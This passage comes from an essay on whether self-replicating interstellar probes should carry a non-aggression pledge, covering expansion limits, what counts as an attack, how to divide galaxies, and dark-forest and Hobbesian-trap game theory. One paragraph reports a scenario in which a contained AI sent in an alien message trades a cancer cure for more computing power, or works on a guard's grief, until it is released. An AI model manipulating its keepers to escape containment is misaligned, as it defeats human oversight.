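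Cook thinks these distant meetings matter for much earlier decisions, because humanity may hand control of the future to an artificial general intelligence whose values and commitments are then locked in. People who influence its design might reduce the chance of conflict with alien civilizations, which he presumes would also be under AI control. His reasoning would apply to a pledge never to attack, though he does not propose one.

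### Expanders that nobody can see

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev disputes that expanding civilizations would be visible. He expects them to send small probes that hibernate for long periods, use little power and leave most of a star system alone. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather in several hours, so such a programme would not require rebuilding a galaxy. If Ivliev is right, we can learn little from the empty sky about whether expanders exist or how fast they travel. Hanson and colleagues accept that they cannot estimate the speed if the changes expanders make are too subtle to notice.

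The estimate of when civilizations meet doesn't depend much on expansion speed. In the model, halving the speed also halves the typical distance between civilizations, so they meet at the same times. Slow, quiet aliens would be closer to humanity's descendants and would meet them about as soon as fast ones would, but with less warning.

This works only if quiet expanders still prevent newcomers from arising, but Ivliev expects them to avoid worlds with life. If they do, newcomers would have no deadline to arise, the date humanity arose would be no evidence of when the expanders will arrive, and some of their probes could already be in the solar system. A seed might find one on an asteroid at its first stop. Ivliev thinks it more likely that no old civilization with this technology arose close enough to reach us, since the alternatives require such civilizations to be very sparse, hidden or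 uniformly restrained.

### How soon something could test the pledge

For colonies descended from Earth, travel time limits how early a meeting could happen. Ivliev calculates that a probe moving at 1% of the speed of light crosses 100 light-years in 10,000 years and the galaxy in 10 million. If seeds travel ten light-years at a time and spend 1,000 years replicating at each stop, as in Freitas's design, the stops add another 10 million years to a crossing of the galaxy.

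Disputes between sister colonies could test a non-aggression pledge within about 1,000 years, while expanding aliens might not test it for a billion years. A pledge meant for aliens may therefore have to last about a million times longer than one meant for sister colonies.

| Who a colony could meet | Likely distance | Earliest meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Sister colonies around nearby stars | Up to 100 light-years | Within 1,000 years at 10% of light speed, or 10,000 years at 1% |
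| Colonies on the far side of the galaxy | Up to 100,000 light-years | 1 million years at 10% of light speed, or 10 million at 1%, plus stops |
| Expanding aliens | Hundreds of millions of light-years or more | 200 million to 2 billion years in Hanson and colleagues' model, or possibly never |
| Quiet alien probes, if they exist | Possibly within the solar system | Any time |

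## What counts as an attack when stars and galaxies are being claimed

Expanding civilizations will mostly compete for stars and galaxies that nobody is using yet. The value of a pledge never to attack therefore depends on whether taking them counts as an attack under the pledge.

The closest legal model is the UN General Assembly's 1974 *Definition of Aggression*, which defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state. Whoever uses force first is presumed to be the aggressor, but the Security Council may decide that an act was too minor to count. The examples include invasion, bombardment, blockade and sending armed bands, and the Council may add others. According to the United Nations' own commentary, the Council has rarely if ever used the definition. A seed could not simply copy this text, because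 it depends on known borders and a council that can settle doubtful cases afterwards.

### Four definitions and seven hard cases

The makers of a seed could define an attack under the pledge in at least four ways, adapted here from general ideas about law and conflict.

- Destruction: damaging another party's people, machines or habitats.
- Entry: going into territory that another party holds.
- Taking: using matter or energy that another party has claimed.
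- Disabling: reducing another party's ability to act. Dam, writing on first strikes, similarly treats an attack as an attempt to remove the other side's capacity.

| Is it an attack? | Destruction | Entry | Taking | Disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling a star that a neighbour has claimed but not reached | No | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Claiming a whole galaxy with one probe | No | No | Only if someone claimed it earlier | Yes |
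| Dismantling a system with primitive life | Yes, if microbes count | No | No | No |
| Sending a signal that takes over the receiver's computers | Only if something breaks | Only if a signal can "enter" | Arguably | Yes |
| Hiding dormant replicators in a neighbour's system | No | Yes | Barely | Not until they wake |
| Risking a catastrophe that would reach everyone | Only if it happens | No | No | Only if it happens |
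| Stopping mass suffering by force | Usually | Yes | Often | Yes |

Suppose a colony announces by radio that it claims a star ten light-years away. A neighbour five light-years beyond the star hears this 15 years later. If the neighbour launched a seed towards the star at half the speed of light on the day of the announcement, the seed landed five years before the neighbour heard the claim. If announcements create ownership, the neighbour has attacked by accident, and anyone with a transmitter can claim the galaxy.

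Requiring a probe to land before making a claim helps only a little, because one probe could still claim billions of stars. A rival that arrived a century later would have spent its fuel on stopping and could not leave without mining something, so it would have to shut down or break the pledge.

Existing space law avoids this question by not recognizing claims to territory in space. As Haqq-Misra (2023) explains in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from acquiring territory in space by use, occupation or first arrival. They may use what they find, and they still own the machines they send. A self-replicating factory would make it harder to separate owning machines from owning territory, because it turns the planet it stands on into more machines.

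The treaty also requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and most government space agencies follow international limits on how many microbes a probe may carry. But sterilizing a seed would not protect a planet's native microbes if the seed took the planet apart for metal. A pledge that protects only colonies and civilizations would not cover those microbes, even if they might have evolved into a civilization after a few billion years. The makers could add a separate rule protecting life, but the seed would then have to recognize forms of life that nobody on Earth has seen.

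A signal can do harm without anything crossing a border. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, imagine a friendly message that contains an AI and instructions for running it. The receivers run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in exchange for slightly more computing power, or tries to persuade a guard whose daughter is dying, and eventually someone lets it out. Even unpacking a compressed message means running the sender's instructions. Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can be certain of making a complex message safe, but they would still read one because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

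Lawyers already disagree about when a cyber operation counts as force or an armed attack, which is a milder version of this problem. According to the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium*, several states judge a cyber operation by whether its "scale and effects" match those of ordinary force. France goes further and says that breaking into military systems to weaken French defences could count as force even without physical damage. In 2019 the Dutch government said there was no international consensus on whether an operation with grave effects but no deaths or physical damage could be an armed attack. It may be easier for a pledge to restrict what a colony sends than to define an attack. Hippke and Learned advise humanity to transmit plain text, pictures and music but no code, and a seed could follow the same rule with strangers.

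A dormant replicator does no damage, but once activated, even a small one could grow into a huge factory. A ban on weapons would not reliably cover replicators, since much space equipment, such as the lasers that push probes, has both peaceful and military uses. The pledge could instead forbid leaving anything that can grow in a neighbour's system. This works less well if the replicator was there first, because a civilization that planted one on an asteroid a million years ago could say that the neighbour is the intruder.

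A reckless physics experiment that might destroy the galaxy doesn't count as an attack under any of the definitions until it goes wrong, and by then no one would survive to object. Forethought's code for nightwatchmen therefore bans destroying the universe separately from violating property rights. A pledge could limit how much risk a colony may impose on others, but someone would still have to estimate the danger of an experiment that nobody has tried.

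### Four ways to divide the same space

Several of these cases depend on who owns matter that nobody has used yet. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) gives an example in which civilizations A and B are 3 billion light-years apart, measured on a map that stretches with the universe. B sets out when it sees A begin, and both expand at half the speed of light. By then, A's front is already halfway to B, because it advanced while the light was travelling.

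Olson assumes that the first to reach a galaxy owns all of it, and that the two civilizations neither share nor fight. The border then runs through the points that both fronts reach at the same time:

$$r_A - r_B = d$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the distances from the two home systems, and $d$ is how far A had spread when B started, in this case 1.5 billion light-years. The border is a bowl-shaped surface that curves around B. On the straight line between the two, A gets three quarters of the distance. B's final volume is

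$$V_B = \frac{\pi}{3}(1-v)\left[3Lv^2X^2(1+v) + 2v^3X^3 - L^3(1-v)^2(1+v)\right]$$

where $v$ is the speed as a share of light speed, $L$ is half the distance between the civilizations, and $X$, about 16.7 billion light-years, is how far light leaving B today could ever travel. This gives B about 855 cubic billion light-years, and the matching formula gives A about 3,340. Other rules would divide the same total very differently.

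| Rule | A's share | B's share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border where the fronts meet | 80% | 20% | Rewards speed and an early start |
| First use | 80% at first | 20% at first | Unused galaxies stay open to others |
| First arrival, using fast markers | 93% | 4% | A also owns 3% that only B could settle |
| Equal division | 50% | 50% | A must give up galaxies it reached first |

A border where the fronts meet needs no treaty, and both sides can see where it is. Olson expects seeds to fill a galaxy faster than they cross to the next one, so a rule that gives each star to whoever uses it first should produce the same border initially. But if A saves most of its stars for later, the rule would let B take them. This would discourage saving, and *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) cites an argument that resources used too early may yield $10^{30}$ times less than they would in the far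 future.

The first-arrival figures assume that landing is enough to claim a galaxy, that bare markers travel at 90% of the speed of light, and that the seeds that settle travel at 50%. A's markers would then be within 300 million light-years of B before B launched anything. Both civilizations would also own vast regions that their settlers could never reach.

Equal division looks fairest, but it would require A to plan ahead. A's front is halfway across when B sets out, and two thirds of the way across when light from B's first launches reaches it. A would have to hand galaxies back or leave some empty for neighbours it had never seen. A could also split into ten civilizations and ask for ten shares. A reader of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* raised a similar worry about dividing space among people, who could clone themselves to get more. The essay proposes banning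 people from selling their shares, citing post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary citizens sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few owners gained control.

Faster travel makes an early start more valuable. If A and B both moved at 90% of the speed of light, A's territory would be nearly seven times larger and B's would hardly grow. Olson also considers a civilization that sees two older ones, each 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in its sky. If all three can travel at more than about 76% of the speed of light, the youngest will eventually meet a border in every direction. Nobody will have attacked it, unless the pledge counts disabling another civilization as an attack.

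### Burning the cosmic commons

Every rule in the table except equal division rewards getting there first. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out where such a race could lead if nobody can enforce claims to unoccupied stars and each star goes to the first seed that lands. The number of successful successors a frontier colony can expect is roughly

$$G = \frac{R}{C\,A}$$

where $R$ is what the colony has gathered for launching seeds, $C$ is the cost of each seed, and $A$ is how many it must launch for one to survive the trip.

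Suppose each colony at the frontier leaves two successors. A colony could then launch a little earlier, or build faster seeds, and still leave one. Its descendants would pull ahead and reach the next stars first. Colonies keep trading growth for speed until no faster strategy can sustain itself. In Hanson's notation, with $x$ the distance between one generation and the next and $T$ the time between them, the frontier settles on the strategy that solves

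$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge 1$$

At that point an average colony leaves just one successor, however many seeds it launches, so a colony that launches a million loses nearly all of them. The colonists need not enjoy living this way. Those who stop to build a lasting society fall behind, so only those who keep moving remain at the frontier.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonies use whatever supports rapid growth for more launches and ignore resources that take longer to develop. Even colonists left far behind the frontier would hurry to catch up if they kept their ancestors' preferences.

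A pledge never to attack would do nothing to stop this race, because nobody in the model attacks anyone. It could even make the race worse by making every early claim permanent.

Researchers disagree about how much such a race would waste. Hanson assumes many generations of varied, independent colonies, which gives selection time to work. He leaves out the resources needed to defend a star, and he says that slower waves of colonists, who might use what the first wave left, need more study. Sandberg replies that seeds sent straight to distant galaxies pass through few generations, so selection has less opportunity to act. He also calculates that speed need not use up much of the universe. Even for probes so fast that the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would limit them, a civilization would have to harvest a region only 464 times wider than for probes at 87% of the speed of light.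 The exception is a race in which both sides have reached the top speed and launch huge numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of winning. Forethought is also unsure how much a race would waste, but worries that it would favour societies that want only to acquire and consume.

Sandberg still thinks settlers should agree on ground rules before they lose contact, since nobody could enforce coordination afterwards. Hanson (2008) also says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate. In an online exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, one participant suggested that colonies could attack all descendants of those who violate property rights. The reply was that colonies would have to treat any probe that couldn't prove its ancestry as an outlaw, and that outlaws who stayed ahead of everyone else might not care. Even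 regions that kept order internally would fear falling behind their neighbours.

A ban on racing to claim stars and galaxies could accompany the non-aggression pledge. In an online discussion of Pope's *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree*, one participant proposes hard rules against interstellar war and runaway colonization. They expect libertarians to call this tyranny, but think it would be worse to let a few selfish settlers deprive astronomical numbers of people of a good life. The second rule would be harder to write because it would have to define "runaway" with a number, such as a maximum speed or a maximum share of a star's energy spent on launches.

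### Harm compared with what?

Saying that A harmed B requires comparing B's position with what it would otherwise have been, and philosophers have long disagreed about the right baseline. In the two-civilization example, A's behavior is the same whichever baseline is used, but B's loss is not. B has lost about 65% of the space it could have had compared with a universe without A, about 59% compared with an equal division, and nothing compared with what it held on the day it met A's front.

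A fourth baseline is what B would have had if A had respected B's rights. This sounds more reasonable, but the makers must first decide what B has a right to, so the definition of attack cannot replace a rule about claims.

A pledge that forbids only destruction would let a colony surround its neighbour, take over the neighbour's computers and settle every star the neighbour was about to reach. Forbidding anything that reduces a neighbour's ability to act would rule out ordinary expansion, since others can't settle a star that one colony has already taken. Under this broader rule, a cautious seed might never launch copies at all. A less cautious seed would have to decide for itself which reductions matter, and its neighbours could not predict what it would decide.

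The most workable compromise is probably to forbid destroying, entering or taking anything that another party already occupies or uses, and to ban specific tactics such as sending code or planting replicators. A separate rule on claims would cover unoccupied space. These bans would still allow encirclement, and clever colonies would find other gaps. But a neighbour could usually tell whether a colony had broken them, which would be hard with a rule against depriving others of future opportunities.

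### Can anyone own a galaxy?

Rules for claims may also wrongly assume that ownership will be enforced and respected. *Celestial Anarchy* (Salter and Leeson, 2014) starts from the problem that governments on Earth define and enforce property within their territory, but nobody has that authority in space. The essay *Dos Capital* doubts that anyone would respect private property in galaxies indefinitely. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

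The objection is strong against titles that exist only in a registry on Earth. An alien civilization would never have agreed to the registry, and a superintelligent colony might ignore it. The objection is weaker against physical possession, which owners can defend without a court. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe because an owner facing invasion could burn them up, leaving the invader with less than it spent on the attack. This would not deter an invader that wanted something other than resources. It also would not protect a distant galaxy that someone has claimed but not reached, because no owner is there to destroy the resources. This is another reason to tie the pledge to what a colony holds and uses.

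### When keeping the peace means tolerating atrocities

Suppose a colony learns that its neighbour is running computers full of minds in agony. Using force to stop this would be an attack under most plausible definitions. Under the UN General Assembly's definition of aggression, no consideration of any kind can justify aggression, though the definition does not change the UN Charter's rules on when force is lawful. On Earth, states can ask the Security Council to act. Colonies in different galaxies would have no such body, so each would have to decide for itself whether force was justified.

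An exception for rescue would badly weaken the pledge. Any colony that wanted a war could claim its neighbour was torturing someone, and nobody far away could easily check. Forethought points out that computers running one kind of mind look much like computers running another when seen from space. Even an honest colony could invade by mistake. If defenders have a large advantage, as Forethought thinks possible, rescuers would often fail anyway.

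A pledge without the exception could require a seed to tolerate suffering far greater than anything in human history. Someone who thinks preventing such suffering matters more than peace has good reason to reject the pledge. The seed could still protest, refuse to trade or offer refuge to anyone who escaped, but these measures may achieve little against a colony that needs nothing from outside.

Colonies descended from Earth could reduce the conflict by accepting a ban on mass suffering before launch and carrying an enforcer on board, as in the nightwatchman proposal. Nobody would then have to invade them to stop such suffering. An alien civilization would not have accepted this ban, so the makers would have to decide in advance whether their seed should leave the aliens alone no matter what they do.

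## Whether striking first is rational

A colony with the pledge gives up the option of destroying a neighbour before the neighbour can destroy it. If striking first is the safest response to a stranger, seeds with the pledge will tend to lose out to seeds without it, and building it in would be unwise. The best-known argument for striking first comes from a novel, and since 2018 several researchers have used game theory to work out when the argument holds.

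### The dark forest argument

In Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), the universe is a forest at night and every civilization is an armed hunter who shoots whatever he finds. The argument for striking first has five premises.

1. Survival is a civilization's first need.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Two civilizations cannot be sure of each other's intentions, or of what each thinks the other intends. The novel calls this the chain of suspicion.
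4. A weak civilization can overtake a strong one in less time than it takes to exchange messages. The novel calls this a technological explosion.
5. A first strike is likely enough to succeed, and cheap enough, to be worth making.

According to the *dark forest argument*, a civilization should hide and destroy any other it detects. The argument doesn't require anyone to be cruel, or the aliens to be biological. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) expects any advanced civilization that humanity meets to be an AI, and uses the dark forest argument as one of two reasons to think it would threaten human survival. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) add a reason for travellers to worry about the fourth premise. Ships moving at nearly the speed of light are easy to destroy, and a new enemy can arise quickly compared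 with the length of their journeys.

The novel presents the first two premises as axioms, but they don't lead to war by themselves. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, rebuilt the argument as a mathematical model with computer-checked proofs and found four conditions under which peace can survive. It can survive if civilizations can verify each other's intentions, if someone enforces treaties between them, if strikes nearly always fail, or if the two sides interact often enough that each behaves well to keep the other's cooperation. Nightwatchmen would enforce treaties, but only among colonies descended from Earth. The last condition depends on patience as well as distance, so a seed that plans for millions of years could cooperate across delays too long for a human government. Ou's formal model doesn't use the limited supply of matter, although competition for matter could make other civilizations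 more dangerous.

The advice to hide is sounder than the advice to strike. In Ou's model, hiding is better than broadcasting when

$$(\lambda_R - \lambda_H)(\rho_D - \rho_0)\,M > B + C$$

Here $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_H$ are the chances that others detect a civilization that broadcasts or hides, $\rho_D$ and $\rho_0$ are its risks of extinction if they do or don't detect it, $M$ is the loss from extinction, $B$ is the benefit of contact and $C$ is the loss from hiding. Suppose broadcasting raises the chance of detection from 1% to 2%, and detection adds five percentage points to the risk of extinction. Broadcasting is then a mistake unless the benefit of contact plus the loss avoided by not hiding is at least 1/2,000 of the loss from extinction.

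A colony has to reveal itself to tell strangers about its non-aggression pledge. A small colony that could otherwise stay hidden may therefore do better to announce its pledge only to those who have already found it. An expanding colony that visibly changes whole galaxies has much less to lose by announcing one.

Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* doubts that hiding would work, since the most powerful civilizations could look at every star with very large telescopes. It also asks who would be left to exterminate others if fear kept everyone from building anything visible.

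### The Hobbesian trap

In a *Hobbesian trap*, each side attacks only because it fears that the other will. The term is named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would fight partly out of fear. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that first contact could be such a trap because the two sides could not talk to each other. They rely on a theory of language in which words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared context. Two civilizations exchanging radio signals have no shared context, and each would wait years or centuries for a reply, so neither could learn what the other's signals mean. If so, an alien civilization could not understand a pledge, let alone decide whether to believe it.

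Some researchers apply a two-player game about the Cold War, in which attacking is the safer choice, to contact with alien civilizations, though they add that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first. They also warn that spreading information about where an alien civilization lives would be dangerous. Sister colonies would have much less trouble understanding each other than humans and aliens would, because they begin with the same languages and technical records.

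The trap is easiest to see in a numerical example where two colonies have just found each other and face the payoffs in the earlier tables.

| | Other keeps the peace | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps the peace** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **First strikes** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both colonies would like peace best, since it pays 10 and even a successful attack on an unready rival pays only 8. But let $r$ be the first colony's estimate of the chance that the other will strike. Its average payoffs are

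$$\text{peace: } 10(1-r) \qquad\qquad \text{strike: } 8(1-r) + 3r = 8 - 5r$$

Striking is better when $8 - 5r > 10 - 10r$, or $r > 0.4$. A colony that thinks its neighbour is as likely to strike as not expects 5.5 from striking and 5 from peace, so it strikes even though it has no wish to harm the neighbour. If the neighbour reasons the same way, both end up with 3.

This is another stag hunt, also called an assurance game. A strategy is *risk-dominant* if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either option, and in this table, striking is risk-dominant. But if the neighbour were better prepared, so that the payoff from a surprise attack fell from 8 to 6, striking would be better only when $r$ exceeded 0.57, and peace would be risk-dominant instead.

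Restraint can also be rational in Hobbes's state of nature. A note in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* relays the point that someone who always attacks first provokes violence from the people she attacks and marks herself as a danger for others to eliminate first.

### What a pledge changes in this game

A pledge does not change the payoffs, so the neighbour's pledge can change the first colony's decision only by lowering $r$. This conclusion applies general game theory to the proposal.

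Suppose the first colony thinks its neighbour will strike with probability $r$. It then hears that the neighbour carries a pledge, which it thinks is genuine with probability $b$. If a fake pledge tells it nothing about the neighbour, its new estimate is

$$r' = (1-b)\,r$$

If the first colony initially sees even odds of an attack, it needs to be only a little over 20% sure that the pledge is genuine for $r'$ to fall below 0.4. If it is initially 90% sure of an attack, it needs to be about 56% sure of the pledge. So a pledge can prevent a war even if the listener mostly disbelieves it, provided that the listener was not already too sure of an attack. A pledge that nobody hears about does not change $r$. An announced pledge might raise $r$ if the listener thinks that attackers are the most likely to make such announcements.

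A genuine pledge also rules out attacks made from fear. If the first colony believes its neighbour's pledge, it no longer has to consider whether the neighbour is frightened, or whether the neighbour thinks the first colony is frightened too, because the neighbour will not strike however frightened it becomes.

The colony making the pledge takes a risk. Suppose both colonies would otherwise attack and get a payoff of 3 each. If the pledge convinces the neighbour, the pledging colony gets 10. If it doesn't, the pledging colony gets 0, because the neighbour attacks and it does not. The pledge is therefore worth making if the chance of convincing the neighbour is above 30%. The makers might also want a pledge because they care what happens to the neighbour, but these payoffs leave that out.

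### How far fear can grow

The chain of suspicion is supposed to push $r$ towards certainty. Suppose a tenth of civilizations would attack regardless. I should fear the other side a little, it should fear my fear, I should fear its fear of my fear, and so on. If the share of peaceful civilizations willing to strike always equals the current level of fear, then after $n$ rounds of this reasoning the estimated chance of a strike is

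$$r_n = 1 - (1-\pi)^{n+1}$$

where $\pi$ is the share that attack regardless. With $\pi$ at 0.1, the estimate passes 90% after 21 rounds. It approaches certainty for any $\pi$ above zero, so the argument seems to need only one dangerous civilization in a million.

Ou's post originally accepted this reasoning, but a revision in September 2026 corrects it. The formula assumes that some peaceful civilizations will strike at almost no provocation, which none of the premises supports. Ou instead calculates how afraid a civilization has to be before it strikes. Let $q$ be the chance that a strike succeeds and $K$ its cost. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target's return strike also succeeds with probability $q$. The average payoffs are then

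$$\text{wait: } -r\,q\,M \qquad\qquad \text{strike: } -(1-q)\,q\,M - K$$

and striking is better when

$$r > 1 - q + \frac{K}{qM}$$

If strikes take few resources and succeed 70% of the time, a civilization strikes only when $r$ is above about 0.3. If 10% of civilizations attack regardless and the peaceful ones are all alike, the peaceful ones know that 10% is too low to make any of them strike, so $r$ stays at 10%. If 35% attacked regardless, the peaceful ones would all strike too, and $r$ would rise to 100%. Making extinction worse doesn't change this much, because even an enormous $M$ can lower the threshold only to $1-q$.

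If the chance of hostility is 10% and a first strike has a 70% chance of success, peace can last if both sides expect it. But striking is still risk-dominant, as it is in this model whenever the chance of success, $q$, exceeds $(1-\pi)/2$, which is 45% here. Ou proves that when the two sides' estimates of the odds of success differ slightly, both make the risk-dominant choice. A pledge could prevent this by giving both sides a reason to expect peace.

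*Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) provides more support for the trap. In its model, thinking about what others think makes the trap worse. A strong civilization may attack if it expects another to overtake it and is unsure what the other intends, and selfish civilizations always produce a warlike universe. However, the model assumes that everyone knows where everyone else is, attacks arrive instantly, and a stronger attacker completely destroys a weaker target. These assumptions remove most reasons an attacker might have to hesitate.

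Ou gets a similar result from a simulation with delays, in which civilizations grow at different rates and learn from the attacks they see. Peaceful civilizations strike 68% of those they find that are at least five times weaker, 1% of those about as strong as themselves, and none that are stronger. Removing the hostile civilizations makes almost no difference. The median share of discoveries that lead to a strike falls from 36% to 1% when a civilization loses 5% as much by striking as it would by going extinct, instead of 0.05%.

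This suggests that a pledge would matter most in a grown colony that finds a weak newcomer, since equals already have reason to leave each other alone. The newcomer would benefit from the colony's pledge, but its own pledge would hardly help it. A newly landed seed is in the newcomer's position, and in the simulation only 13% of newcomers survive their first 100 time steps.

### Retaliation and unseen witnesses

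Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, had already argued that an attacker could rarely be confident enough to strike. The title refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. An attacker that wants to escape punishment must find all the right targets, hit them hard enough, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and have no third civilization that is able and willing to strike it for what it did. The chance of punishment is

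$$P_{\text{punished}} = 1 - P_{\text{found}} \times P_{\text{hit}} \times P_{\text{destroyed}} \times P_{\text{no third party}}$$

If the attacker is 95% sure of each condition, it still has an 18.5% chance of punishment. At 90% each, the chance is 34%.

Such confidence is hard to reach because the attacker's information is old. Korhonen calculates that even with a million civilizations spread evenly through the Milky Way, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. The attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons arrived, because light from the target takes 200 years to reach the attacker and the weapons take at least another 200 to reach the target. By then the target might have built hidden habitats or sent out colony ships. It might also have been a decoy, since an advanced civilization could imitate a weak one to find out who attacks.

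Survivors of a first strike could also rebuild their population. Korhonen estimates that 5,000 people growing at 1% a year could reach seven billion in a little over 700 years. Growth at that rate would take about 1,400 years, but even that is a short reprieve for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

The illustrative 18.5% figure assumes the four chances are independent, but an attacker with excellent telescopes might do well on all of them together. With 95% confidence in each, the chance of punishment could be from 5% to 20%. More importantly, the attacker would compare that chance with the danger of waiting. An 18.5% risk is a good reason not to attack a neighbour that seems harmless, but a colony that thinks it has a 50% chance of being attacked might accept it. Deterrence alone therefore doesn't remove the Hobbesian trap.

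Korhonen also points out that the witnesses are most likely to be relatives of the attacker or the victim, and that avengers might not distinguish between members of the same species, so a colony that attacks aliens could get its peaceful sister colonies killed. The makers of many seeds therefore have a stronger reason to want a pledge than any one colony has to keep it.

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that unseen civilizations could make a first strike less likely. If humanity found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that it had not found. Since none of them has destroyed humanity or its neighbour, something may be preventing attacks. If both sides reason this way, each lowers its estimate that the other will strike, and they escape the trap. In the table above, this reasoning has to bring $r$ below 0.4.

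The weak point of this argument is that it leaves open what prevents civilizations from attacking each other. If some power punishes aggressors, restraint makes sense. But the civilizations might have survived only because they hid well, and hiding no longer protects them once two of them find each other.

Having many civilizations around can also make a known one less safe, as a game in Navarro and Pereau (2026), *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, illustrates. Everyone has discovered the same planet and would like someone to destroy it, but each would rather leave the cost to somebody else. In the standard version of this game, the chance that at least one of $N$ civilizations attacks is

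$$1 - \left(\frac{c}{v}\right)^{N/(N-1)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of attacking and $v$ is what the planet's destruction is worth to each of them. If $c$ is a tenth of $v$, ten civilizations attack with a combined probability of 92%. Suppose five of them then make pledges that the others believe. The remaining five can rely less on somebody else to do it, so the chance of an attack rises to 94%. If all but one make the pledge, the last one attacks for certain. A pledge can make its holder's neighbours safer when they fear only its holder, but here it saves the planet only if everyone makes it.

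Simulations that include witnesses give more mixed results. According to Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Kwan Hong Tan published two models in September 2026. In the first, which has only two civilizations, one strikes as soon as a threshold set by the pair's circumstances is passed. In the second, civilizations come and go, and nearby observers become more hostile when they see an attack. The dark forest appears in this second model only under some conditions.

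In another of Ou's simulations, a hundred civilizations inherit their strategies from survivors. When 10% are always hostile and strikes succeed 70% of the time, the share of the others that strike first falls to 2% or less in every run. Striking was the safer choice at these same values in the two-player game. It does worse in the simulation because most of the civilizations that get struck had not yet found their attacker, so striking them removes few real threats, while failed or witnessed strikes make new enemies. Striking first survives in the simulation only when hostile civilizations are common, strikes almost always succeed and nobody else can see them. Broadcasting also falls to 5% or less, leaving a quiet universe with few attackers beyond the 10% that were always hostile. This partly answers Noahpinion's question about who is left.

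### When nobody knows who else is there

Dam examined sixteen studies of first strikes and found that ten assume a fixed list of players. But a civilization can never be sure it has found everyone nearby who could affect the outcome. Dam calls this situation an *open roster* and asks how much of the usual advice still holds in it.

In the case where striking first looks most justified, colony V has found a neighbour, U, and knows that U will attack it at every opportunity after the first of three steps. V has a 90% chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. U's attack destroys V 99% of the time, and V's strike destroys U 90% of the time. V wants to exist at the start of as many steps as possible.

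If V does nothing, it exists at the start of the first step, has a 90% chance of reaching the second, and has less than a 1% chance of reaching the third. That adds up to 1.91 expected steps. If V strikes at once, its chance of reaching the third step rises to 73%, for a total of 2.63. Striking gives V an extra 0.72 expected steps, provided that nobody else is involved. V would give up this gain if it made an unconditional or no-first-use pledge in this case.

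Now suppose there is another civilization, W, that V hasn't seen and that destroys U before U can attack. W then helps V if V did nothing, but attacks V if V struck U. Nothing V has observed rules this out. If W almost always succeeds, doing nothing gives V nearly 2.8 steps and striking gives it only about 1.9.

Dam's theorem says how likely such interference can be before V loses its guarantee. Let $m$ be the advantage of the better course when no unseen civilization acts, $a$ the chance of getting through a quiet step, and $n$ the number of steps after the first. In the worst case, the other course gains almost $a(n-1)$ steps. If $w$ is the chance that an unseen civilization acts, the better course is sure to stay ahead on average when

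$$(1-w)\,m \ge w\,a(n-1), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w \le \frac{m}{m + a(n-1)}$$

"Acts" here means attacking V, striking U or helping V. Unseen civilizations that exist but do nothing don't count.

In the example, $m$ is 0.72 and $a(n-1)$ is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.445. At or below it, striking is better on average whatever V believes about how unseen civilizations would behave. Above it, whether striking or doing nothing is better depends on those beliefs. The threshold is below one half for every course of action, including cooperation, unless V already knows that every alternative would destroy V.

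| V's decision | Steps after the first | Threshold, nothing assumed | Threshold if no unseen civilization would help V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a known aggressor or do nothing | 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| Strike a known aggressor or do nothing | 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| Strike a known aggressor or do nothing | 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |
| Cooperate with a willing partner or do nothing | 60 | 0.459 | 0.85 |

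The fall to 0.039 over 200 steps depends on help that makes V almost perfectly safe, so it is a weaker argument against striking when the future is long than it seems. Even after a successful strike, V faces a 10% risk in each quiet step, so the strike gains it only about seven steps, however long the period. Near-perfect help could give it nearly 180 steps. If help could raise V's chance of getting through a step only to 99%, Dam's formula gives a threshold of about 0.086, and if nobody helps at all, the threshold stays near 0.47.

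Distance also affects V's decision. If V could assume that no unseen civilization was close enough to respond before the fifth later step, the threshold over six steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.768. V could reasonably think this likely, but it couldn't be certain.

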